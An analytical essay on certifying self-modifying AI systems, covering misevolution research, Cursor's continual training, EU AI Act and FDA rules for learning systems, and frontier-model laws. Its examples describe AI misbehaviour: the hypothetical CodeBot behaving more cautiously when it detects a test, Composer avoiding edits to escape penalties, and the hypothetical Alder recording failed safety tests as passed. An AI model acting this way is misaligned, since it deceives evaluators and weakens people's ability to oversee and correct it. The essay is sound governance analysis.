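# Can Testing and Monitoring Certify Self-Modifying AI Systems?

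## Self-modifying systems and what certifying one would mean

A self-modifying system is an AI system whose own operation changes its weights, memory, tools, code or workflow in ways that affect its later behaviour. The weights are the numbers that store what a model learned in training. The other parts belong to the software around the model. Memory is the model's stored notes, tools are the programs it can call, code is what runs it, and workflow is the order in which it works through a task. Regulators and developers decide whether an AI system may operate largely by testing it as it is at the time. If the system later changes itself, the test results describe an earlier version than the one in use.

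*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and explains why, gives a little help with exploiting known vulnerabilities while including warnings, and writes secure code by default. CodeBot passes and goes on sale. From then on, its weights change whenever a user accepts a suggestion, rejects one or types a correction. If the evaluation took place in January, its findings may no longer hold for the CodeBot that people are using in June.

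Without further argument, the January report is weak evidence about CodeBot in June. The essay describes several ways CodeBot could change in between. Security researchers might discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it could absorb exploitation techniques that nobody meant to teach it. Users, most of them annoyed professionals with a real need, might push back when it refuses, and over thousands of conversations it could learn to refuse less readily because giving way tends to satisfy people. CodeBot might also come to recognise the formal phrasing of a test and behave more cautiously there than in ordinary use. These are thought experiments, although researchers had already measured losses of safety in real self-improving agents by the time the essay appeared. The January report remains accurate about CodeBot in January, but applying it to June requires assuming that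 nothing in between altered the tested properties, and no January test can establish that.

### Why freezing lets a test result last

Developers of large language models usually follow the sequence that Oxford AIGI writes as Train → Freeze → Evaluate → Deploy. They train a model, stop changing its weights, give it to evaluators and then release it. Because the weights are frozen, customers use the same model that the evaluators examined, so the test results apply to it. The tests can still miss things.

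Frozen models change in steps. A developer collects feedback, trains a second CodeBot, evaluates it and releases it in place of the first. Each evaluation report stays valid until the next release. Outsiders have to trust developers about some of this because, as the essay concedes, companies disclose little about how often they update the models they serve.

Continual learning, in which a model keeps adjusting as it meets new data, removes the step. It also makes a "version" harder to define, since it is unclear whether CodeBot becomes a new version after a million conversations or after ten million. Strictly, a version is the exact state of a system (weights, memory, tools, code, workflow) at one moment, and an update is any change that turns one version into the next. By that definition, CodeBot passes through an enormous number of versions by June, most of them indistinguishable in practice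 from the ones just before and after. Drift is the gradual departure of behaviour from what evaluators measured at approval. Ten thousand updates might produce negligible drift, while a single bad update can change behaviour abruptly.

### Evidence, control and certificates

Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or machines, for inputs or situations that make a system fail. A red-teamer working on CodeBot might pose as a penetration tester and keep rewording a request for malware until CodeBot complies or the red-teamer runs out of ideas. Behavioural evaluation measures what a system does on a chosen set of tasks, without relying on knowledge of its internals. For example, an evaluator might give CodeBot 500 programming exercises and count how many of its answers follow accepted secure-coding guidelines. Successful red-teaming shows that a failure exists, whereas this evaluation gives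 a rate measured only on those 500 exercises.

Monitoring means observing a system in use to detect failures or changes in time to act. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an example from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Cursor's assistant, Composer, learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because its training penalised bad code but not a failure to write code. Through monitoring, Cursor's engineers noticed that the share of conversations in which Composer edited anything was falling, and they changed the reward.

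Controllability is the ability of the responsible people to inspect, correct, restrict, stop and roll back a system. If the June CodeBot were controllable, its operator could find out what it has learned since January, correct bad behaviour it has picked up, cut off its access to a customer's files, switch it off and restore the January weights. Controllability is separate from good behaviour, so a rude CodeBot may be easy to control. Even a perfectly polite one is hard to control if nobody kept a copy of the January weights.

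A certificate is a justified claim that a system has a stated property under stated conditions. It is the basis for permitting the system to operate. For example, a certificate might be the claim that January's CodeBot, running without internet access, halts within one second of an operator's command. The justification would be the test logs and an argument based on them. A log of a thousand successful halts is evidence for the claim, but the argument must also show that those thousand cases cover the stated conditions.

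### Four places where change can occur

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, divide an agent (a language model that acts through tools over many steps) into four components that can change: model, memory, tools and workflow. They write the update rule as

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

where θ is the set of old components, τ the record of what the agent did on a task, r the feedback it received, and θ′ the new set. In words: new components = f(old components, record of actions, feedback). One application of f may change a single component or all four, and the next task starts from θ′.

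Different methods modify different components. In Absolute-Zero, one model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them, and the training that follows changes its weights. SE-Agent, a coding agent, distils strategies from past attempts and stores them in memory. Other agents save scripts they wrote for one job as tools for later jobs, or fetch tools from public code repositories. AFlow represents workflows as code, searches over possible ones, and keeps those that perform well. In this scheme, an agent that rewrites its own program is changing its tools or its workflow, depending on which part it rewrites.

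Designers choose f to maximise total utility over a run of tasks. Utility usually means performance, and safety does not appear in the rule. Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for the unintended harmful changes that can result from an agent's self-improvement.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, split f into three steps, which shows where a check could go. The first step proposes candidate updates. The second selects one of them, or none, based on its estimated usefulness and a condition that represents the required safety and authorisation evidence. The third commits the selected update or quarantines it. The procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed update is the gate, and its false acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts an update, given that the update is unsafe. A gate that accepts 3 of every 100 unsafe updates has a false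 acceptance rate of 3%. The share of accepted updates that are unsafe also depends on how often unsafe ones are proposed. Chen and colleagues caution that passing any gate shows only compliance with the controls that somebody thought to include.

Memory is the component where change is easiest to underestimate. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that stores its past conversations along with the feedback they earned. Conversations that ended in a refund earned good feedback. When a new customer writes in, the software retrieves similar past cases and adds them to the model's input. The model picks up the pattern and offers a refund that the customer never requested. Its weights are identical to the ones the evaluators tested, but its output also depends on its input, which the memory has changed.

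Oxford AIGI would leave this case out. The essay limits the problem to changes to weights, arguing that a model that recalls a user's name or reads a file is only looking something up. Someone can delete stored text that turns out to be harmful, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. Chen and colleagues instead include agents that write or revise what they will later retrieve in their core subject, though not systems that only retrieve from a fixed collection of documents.

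The wider definition, given at the start of this section, is better for certification because the refund agent's test results are as outdated as CodeBot's. The essay is still partly right about repair, since deleting a note is far easier than editing weights. But by the time anyone deletes the note, the agent may have summarised it into a general rule or built it into a tool, which would remain after the note is gone. Chen and colleagues' survey of 683 papers found little evidence on how to repair such rules and tools.

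### Three cases, and how far each has come

The term "self-modifying" covers at least three arrangements, which differ in who makes the change and who can inspect the result before it has consequences.

One kind of self-modifying system changes after deployment, while people use it. Changes to such a system's memory are more familiar than changes to its weights, which are rare. Oxford AIGI wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models, and Chen and colleagues still described deployed language models as largely static in October. Cursor's model Composer is an exception, or close to one. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from users' sessions, converts the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then checks the new version for significant regressions on a set of evaluations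 and releases it if there are none. The cycle takes about five hours. Daily Dose of DS, an online course, dates Cursor's account of the process to March 2026. Cursor had earlier used the technique on Tab, the model behind its code suggestions. Rolling out a new Tab model and gathering data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Composer does not select its own updates. Cursor's staff designed the reward and the pipeline does the training, so Composer modifies itself only in the sense that its interactions with users supply the training data. Composer is also briefly frozen and tested in every cycle, while CodeBot is never frozen. Jackson and colleagues say these tests check whether the assistant has become worse at its work, and mention no red-teaming. A market for the method is also forming. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, sells automatic retraining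 of open models from feedback gathered during use, and that its customers include the legal-software company Harvey and the chip maker Nvidia.

The second arrangement is an agent that deliberately rewrites the code it runs on. Such agents exist mostly in research. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code in 2025, and Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of recursive self-improvement, lists several newer agents that alter their own tools, memory and surrounding software. One of them, AIDE², reportedly ran unattended for eight days and found seven improvements to itself. The overview is a secondary account, so its figures may be inaccurate, but it clearly reports that the underlying models stayed the same.

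In November 2026, self-modification extended to model weights on a small scale. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu et al., 2026) reports that an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them without any training run and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on mathematics problems it had not seen. The abstract describes accuracy that only rises over eight consecutive sessions. But The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the model submitted three edits in those sessions and withdrew five, and that each session restarted from the original weights, so the gains do not accumulate. It adds that nobody appears to have replicated the result. Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), published two months before the preprint, concluded that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at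 producing further ones. It found no demonstration of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

In the remaining arrangement, which involves the largest companies, a laboratory uses its existing AI systems to help design, train or test a new model, called a successor. This is now routine, with people still in charge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls humans "still central to AI development", even though the company's agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the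 company's coding agent.

The evaluation organisation METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on a similar question. According to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders can only partly check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

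Unlike CodeBot, a successor is a separate model that the laboratory can freeze and test before anyone outside uses it. This makes certification easier, but an AI system may have helped write the tests, which complicates it.

### Three strengths of certificate

Call the version that evaluators examined v₀, and call the versions that later updates produce from it v₁, v₂ and so on. A certificate of controllability could then assert any of the following:

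- v₀ is controllable.
- v₁ will be controllable, whatever the system encounters (within stated limits) before its first update.
- Every later version will be controllable, with no end date.

Evidence for the weakest claim comes from examining an existing system. A developer can renew that evidence by testing each new version, as Cursor does in its cycle, although Cursor tests for performance, not controllability.

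The claim about v₁ is different because v₁ = f(v₀, τ, r), and neither the record τ nor the feedback r exists on the day of approval. CodeBot's users, for example, have not yet typed their corrections. A certifier therefore has to show either that f produces a controllable system for every record and all feedback within the stated limits, or that any system the gate passes will be controllable, subject to the gate's error rate. Either way, the certifier is now certifying a procedure, and testing v₀ more thoroughly helps little.

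The unlimited claim would follow by induction from two premises, that v₀ is controllable and that every permitted update to a controllable version yields another controllable version. The second premise is by far the harder to establish, since it covers every version the system could reach, including versions unlike anything evaluators have seen. The formula also makes certification look easier than it is, because it holds f constant. An agent that can rewrite its own code may be able to rewrite the procedure that updates it, or the gate, and then each update must also preserve the soundness of the gate. Liu and colleagues ask for much less. According to The Rio Times, their paper calls for a person to approve every model that a model has made, which amounts to seeking a new certificate of the weakest kind each time.

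## How product law approves systems that keep learning

Product law sets the conditions for selling goods such as lifts, toys and pacemakers. Usually somebody examines a product once against written requirements, and again after it is altered, so a product that keeps altering itself would need one examination after another. The European Union and the United States address this problem in much the same way. The manufacturer describes future changes in advance, and whoever assesses the product assesses those changes too. The approval then covers v₀ and a stated set of possible later versions.

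### The European procedure

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party assessment under existing EU safety legislation. Many diagnostic devices qualify this way. A system can also be high-risk because of its purpose, and Annex III lists such purposes in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. General-purpose models have separate rules.

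Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it needs a conformity assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, defines this as the process of demonstrating whether the system fulfils the high-risk requirements. These concern risk management, data, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The provider, the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name, is responsible for the assessment. For many medical devices, the provider must also bring in a notified body, an outside organisation that the authorities have designated to assess products.

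If the system changes after that, Article 3(23) determines whether the old assessment still counts. Its definition of a "substantial modification" has this structure:

substantial modification = a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, AND that (affects compliance with the requirements OR modifies the intended purpose)

An unforeseen change is therefore not substantial if it does not affect the system's compliance or purpose. A planned change is not substantial either, even if it noticeably alters how the system performs.

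The law treats a substantially modified system as new, and Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment even if the same hospital keeps using it. The second assessment can be lighter than the first. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by Daniel Schnurr for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), cites the European Commission's guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. A third party that makes a substantial modification becomes the new provider and takes over the provider's duties. A system that modifies itself has no such third party, so responsibility presumably stays with the original provider.

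Article 43(4) also contains the exception that matters most for self-modifying systems. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes to it and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, the part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the European Commission, adds that an assessment must have covered those changes at that time. The provider therefore has to state what learning may change, and somebody has to examine that statement.

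According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act does not specify how much detail a provider must give when defining the permitted range of changes. CERRE reads the exception as ending at the limits set in the original risk assessment, because changes beyond them could create new risks. It also observes that the provider can choose how broad to make that assessment. A broader assessment takes more work at the start but spares the provider reassessments later.

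### What the Act requires while the system is in use

Article 15 addresses feedback loops, a hazard specific to systems that keep learning. Suppose a diagnostic system wrongly clears a patient, so the hospital orders no biopsy. The case enters the database as a correct negative, and the system then trains on its own error. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to mitigate any loops that remain. This duty covers how providers build the learning process, so an assessor can check it before the system has learned anything.

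Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge of a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, disregard or override its outputs, and stop it. These abilities cover much of controllability, but the list doesn't include restoring an earlier version. A radiologist who can stop the system may also still not know what it has learned since approval.

Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime, and to use the data to evaluate whether the AI system still complies. The Act defines the purpose of this monitoring as finding any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Article 12 requires the AI system to log events, including those relevant to spotting a possible substantial modification. Both articles matter because an approval that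 covers only the described changes depends on someone noticing any others.

Providers do not have to meet the high-risk requirements yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with an Annex III purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under product-safety legislation, such as medical devices. The legislators rewrote a neighbouring paragraph of Article 43 but did not change the definition of substantial modification or the exception for learning systems. They also gave the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification when CERRE's paper appeared in June 2026.

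Under a transitional rule, high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A learning system that a private clinic bought in 2027 could therefore run for years without any assessment under the Act. It would then have no list of pre-determined changes to check its actual changes against.

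### The American change control plan

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device may be sold. Its instrument for learning devices is the predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits together with the device. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts:

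- a description of modifications, which states the planned changes to the device
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them
- an impact assessment, which weighs their effects

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the described changes without a new submission for each. A change outside the plan, or one that fails the plan's acceptance criteria, needs a new submission, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025) explains. The guidance is not binding, but plans have a basis in statute.

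*Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the FDA recommends limiting these plans to a limited number of modifications, each specific enough for the manufacturer to verify and validate. The European exception has no comparable guidance yet, so the American plans are the best available indication of what such a description might look like.

Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung disease without surgery, has gone through an update of this kind. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the procedure. The manufacturer retrained the model and made sure that no patient appeared in both the training and the test data. Before the new version could go into use, it had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The protocol also required a comparison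 with the old version to confirm that the new one was no worse for particular groups of patients. Fibresolve is a locked device, meaning its model stays fixed between updates.

That makes it a poor example of a system that keeps learning, and locked devices are the norm. In December 2024, the trade publication Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the American market as locked. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for governing adaptive medical AI, marketed devices are still generally locked, and even a change within an authorised plan requires controlled validation. The FDA's guidance would permit more, since it covers both manual updates and automatic ones that software implements without human review, according to an analysis in the National Law Review.

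It is unknown how many authorised plans use that freedom, because the published figures do not separate automatic learning from manual updates. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports a count by Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University. Of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had a change control plan. At most 43 of those devices can therefore have had an authorised plan for automatic learning, and given how common locking is, the true number is probably far lower. So both regimes have a legal route for systems that learn in use, but there is very little experience of using it.

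### One diagnostic system, two kinds of change

Suppose a system scores each chest scan between 0 and 1 and alerts a radiologist when the score reaches a threshold, initially 0.50. As a hospital's mix of patients changes, the system adjusts the threshold by itself, but never below 0.40 or above 0.60.

For a threshold t, the two measures of accuracy are

sensitivity(t) = P(score ≥ t, given disease)

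specificity(t) = P(score < t, given no disease)

Raising t never lets more patients reach the threshold, whether they are ill or healthy, so sensitivity can only fall or stay the same and specificity can only rise or stay the same. Across the permitted range, the worst sensitivity is therefore at 0.60 and the worst specificity at 0.40. If the manufacturer tests those two settings and both results are acceptable, every setting in between is acceptable too, whatever the system learns. This holds for patients like those in the test, but not necessarily for a hospital whose patients have become very different.

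Both regimes can handle this. In Europe, the provider would put the range, the retuning rule and the test results into the technical documentation. Once the notified body has assessed them, later retuning inside the range falls under the exception in Article 43(4). In the United States, the description of modifications would include the range and specify that the changes are automatic and differ between hospitals. The protocol would specify the data the system uses and the results each new threshold must achieve, and the impact assessment would weigh missed cases against false alarms. China's regulator would apparently refuse. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that the regulator does not allow medical devices to learn while in use, and requires a locked algorithm that gives identical results for identical inputs.

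If the system may also rewrite its feature extraction, the code that picks out the properties of a scan used to compute the score, the reasoning about the two endpoints fails, because it depends on each scan keeping its score. A rewritten extractor might rely on the texture of the lung, or on a mark that one brand of scanner leaves on its images, if the ward with the sickest patients uses that brand. Nobody can list the possible extractors at approval, or find two extreme ones that bound the rest.

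A provider might instead describe the result in its documentation, permitting any extractor that reaches 90% sensitivity on a fixed set of test scans. It is debatable whether this satisfies Article 43(4). The exception covers changes "to the high-risk AI system and its performance", and this description specifies only a minimum level of performance. Recital 128 also requires the changes to be assessed at the start, which is hard to do for code that does not yet exist. The new extractor would more likely count as an unforeseen change and, if it affects compliance, require a new assessment. The recital lists a change of software architecture among the changes that may affect compliance.

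An American manufacturer would probably fare no better. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that an authorised plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement. The manufacturer would need to make a new submission if the device rewrote its extractor outside the plan.

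### Does advance description need a known set of changes?

The example suggests a general objection to both regimes. An approval can extend to future versions only if the assessor has examined them, either individually or through a property that covers them all, as the endpoints did for the threshold. Neither is possible with open-ended self-modification. Describing changes in advance would then work only for systems whose possible changes are already known, which are the least worrying ones.

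A regulator can approve changes whose results are unknown, provided that each new version must pass a test before release, but the approval is only as reliable as that test. When Fibresolve's manufacturer retrained the model, nobody could have specified the new weights in advance. The plan described a procedure instead, which included testing the finished version before release. The manufacturer also chose when to retrain and when to release. A system that rewrites itself during use may do both at inconvenient times.

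Defenders of the law have a simpler reply, which is that it doesn't depend on foreseeing every change. An assessor has already considered any change that falls within the description, and a change outside it that matters triggers a reassessment, so on paper there is no gap. A provider who wrongly predicts how its system will develop loses the benefit of the exception and must repeat the procedure, which seems fair.

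But somebody must know that the change has happened. With ordinary software this is easy, because an engineer prepares the release and can ask the legal department about it first. When the diagnostic system rewrites its own extractor, it does so without anyone preparing a release. The duty to reassess begins immediately, but the system may be reading scans with the new code until a person finds out.

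The provider is the obvious party to check for changes, because it can compare a digital fingerprint of the running code with that of the approved code and immediately detect any difference. Checking the threshold is even easier, since the software need only confirm that the number lies between 0.40 and 0.60. Determining whether a new extractor affects compliance is much harder and requires new testing. Fingerprints are also of little use for a system whose memory or weights change all day by design, because every comparison will show a difference. The provider also has a conflict of interest, since it decides whether a change is substantial and pays for the reassessment if it is. For Annex III systems, there is often no outsider to correct that decision, because the European Union's list of assessment codes currently provides notified bodies only for the biometric ones.

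Doctors would struggle to notice if the new extractor lowered sensitivity from 92% to 86%. Out of every 100 ill patients, the system would miss 14 instead of 8. The radiologist would receive no alert for any of them, and would learn of the extra six only if their disease came to light some other way. The oversight that Article 14 requires helps most with outputs that look wrong, but a missed case looks like a healthy patient. Even with good records, it would take time to collect enough cases to detect the drop statistically.

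Regulators see even less. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture gradual degradation, because such degradation is not a reportable event. Of the 43 American change control plans Dabek counted, about a quarter reported no plan for notifying users of modifications. In Europe, CERRE finds that a third party that modifies a system has no clear duty to tell the original provider, and doubts that a provider with many customers could monitor everything they do with its product.

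CERRE's medical example shows that the gap can arise even if everybody follows the rules. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery, B uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and C uses it to set the sensitivity of its alarms after the operation. C's output helps D allocate beds. The vendor of A recalibrates it on a larger group of recent patients, and it becomes more accurate for the elderly. A declared plan covers the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But A's scores now have a different meaning, and C was validated on the old ones. C may start missing deteriorating patients, even though C itself has not changed.

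Here the reply fails completely, because no single system has changed in a way that requires reassessment. Article 72 helps somewhat, since it requires monitoring to include interactions with other AI systems where relevant. But the vendor of C would still have to learn that A had changed, and the vendor of A has little reason to know that C exists.

The reply is therefore right about the law but too optimistic about practice. It works when a system cannot start using a new version until a person or a reliable program has compared that version with the approved description. Neither the definition of substantial modification nor Article 43(4) explicitly requires this technical restriction on updates. Without it, reassessment starts only after someone detects the change, and patients may have been exposed to the unassessed version for weeks by then.

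### CERRE's proposals

CERRE makes six recommendations for the Commission's guidelines. The most practical is to define more clearly when a change affects compliance. The guidelines could list criteria, such as new functions that raise the risk or a significant shift in bias or robustness, and give examples of changes that do and do not count. CERRE also recommends distinguishing between changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the human arrangements. This distinction suits self-modifying systems because an agent may acquire a tool or revise its own instructions without changing its model. The paper's sample cases are harder to classify than they look. In one, an employer uses a vendor-supplied setting to lower the cut-off score for shortlisting job applicants, which may shift the risk even though no code or training data has changed.

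CERRE's second recommendation, on changes of purpose, is for guidance on when widening a system's use within one listed area becomes substantial. It warns against a reading so broad that companies stop improving their products for fear of new paperwork, and says routine updates should normally stay outside the regime. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all of which would benefit from that position. CERRE states that the views are the author's alone. The worry about discouraging useful updates is reasonable in any case, because a hospital is not safer if paperwork deters its vendor from correcting a model.

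CERRE also asks for guidance on systems that never had an assessed baseline. For example, a general-purpose assistant with no declared high-risk purpose might gain tools and the ability to plan, then begin ranking job applicants as one step in a larger task. The existing rule depends on identifying a person or company that changed the system's purpose. CERRE considers it poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour, and leaves open whether the provider or the operator should be responsible.

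Its remaining recommendations are to mark the boundary between testing a new version and putting it on the market, to specify who must notify whom of modifications, and to align the AI Act with product laws that use the same terms differently. Clearer notification duties would help the four-system hospital most. They would help less with the self-rewriting extractor, because a vendor cannot report modifications it does not know about.

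CERRE suggests that the Commission consider a periodic reassessment, as a backstop, of whether many small updates, none substantial alone, together amount to a substantial modification. This would catch some of the drift that the ordinary trigger misses, because the review would take place even if nobody had noticed a change. CERRE acknowledges the extra burden and proposes no interval, though the backstop's effectiveness would depend on it. A system that updated every five hours, as Cursor's coding model does, would go through about 1,750 versions between annual reviews.

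## How frontier AI rules treat systems that help build their successors

The product rules described above apply to a product that changes. The harder case is an old model that helps build its successor. It may have written the successor's training code or graded its safety tests, and it may never have been released.

Suppose a laboratory builds a model, Alder, that it never sells. For six months, copies of Alder write code and run experiments for a second model, Birch, which the laboratory then sells. Nobody notices that Alder sometimes records failed safety tests as passed, so Birch may reach the market with weaknesses that its test records do not show. A rule that applied only at release would require tests of Birch but not of Alder, even though Birch's test results depend partly on Alder's work.

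The rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) apply mainly when a model is released, but all of them also cover some of what happens inside the lab before release.

### What Article 55 and the Code of Practice require

The European Union's central provision is Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm to, for example, public health or security. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

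Article 55 does not specify how often a provider must test, but the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) does. The Code is optional, and providers may show compliance in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026.

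A provider that signs the Code must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It identifies the risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. Model evaluations can include question sets, red-teaming and studies of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. Some testing must be open-ended, to find behaviour that nobody thought to look for. The provider must also leave a safety margin for uncertainties, including the possibility that the model may become more capable after the assessment.

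The provider runs lighter evaluations throughout the model's life, at trigger points it chooses, such as a date or an amount of training. After release, it monitors the model through methods such as user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, and logs. It must also give independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards.

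Under the Code, the provider submits a Model Report justifying its decision about a model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Code's main rule on change is that the provider must update this report and repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code lists further training, new tools and greater computing power during use as possible grounds. For its most capable models, the provider must update the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions, including one for models that have not changed.

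The deadline for a new assessment depends on how the change came about. If the provider deliberately changes a model and sells the changed version, the new assessment must come first. For other changes, the provider has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of them. Either deadline could apply to CodeBot, the hypothetical assistant that learns from every correction, because its provider deliberately built the learning process but did not choose any particular update. If every update counts as deliberate, the provider must run a full assessment before each one, which would make continual learning impractical. If none does, the provider can assess CodeBot after it has changed.

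### Loss of control, and use before release

Loss of control is one of four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess. It covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is close to a loss of controllability, although it omits the ability to inspect a system or restore an earlier version. The Code names self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models among the causes. It also lists the capability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, so Birch's assessors would have reason to test for that capability.

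The Code also covers internal use, so a signatory may proceed with developing a model or using it in-house only if the risks are acceptable. In its Model Report, the signatory must state how the model has helped to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. But a Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. Alder never goes on the market, so the AI Office would learn of it, if at all, from Birch's report in July.

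It is uncertain whether the Act itself covers Alder. Article 55 mentions risks from "development", but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. However, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that a model also counts as on the market if its provider builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not extend to models with systemic risk. A regulator could therefore argue that Alder is in service once the laboratory's staff rely on it every day. The laboratory could reply that Alder is still a research model, and that nothing has reached the European market if all of those staff work in California.

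Another gap concerns successors that look no more dangerous than their predecessors. If a model scores no higher than an already assessed one on light benchmarks, and the provider knows of no difference that would materially raise a risk, the model can count as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. The provider then need not give outside evaluators the access described above. Equal benchmark scores are evidence of equal capability, but they provide little evidence about whether people can still correct or stop the model. The condition about known differences would not catch Alder's fault in the example, because nobody has noticed it.

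The AI Office may also lack the staff to pursue such questions. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, the chapter's drafters wrote that nobody at the office had the job of following developments at the frontier. They wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for developers of frontier models. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds them very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires audits. At the end of 2026, only California's was in force.

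| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer assesses | Catastrophic risk, using methods from its own framework | Much the same | Much the same |
| When it must report again | Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model | Much the same | Much the same |
| Does internal use count? | Yes, with regular summaries to the state | Yes | Yes, with regular summaries to the state |
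| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties in 2028 |

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian law, which covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a safety framework. The law requires no particular test, but the framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

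The framework must also describe how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new public report. California thus lets the developer both write and apply the definition, whereas European product law defines a substantial modification and leaves the provider to apply it. A version of the Illinois bill published by the Illinois General Assembly takes the same approach as California.

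California regulates internal use of models more strictly than updates to them. Developers must assess the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Their frameworks must also cover how they review these assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose. In the example, the Office would probably receive two summaries covering Alder before Birch's release. The public would see neither, because the summaries are exempt from disclosure. The developer also wouldn't have to publish a report on Alder, because that requirement applies only when a model is "deployed", which means given to a third party.

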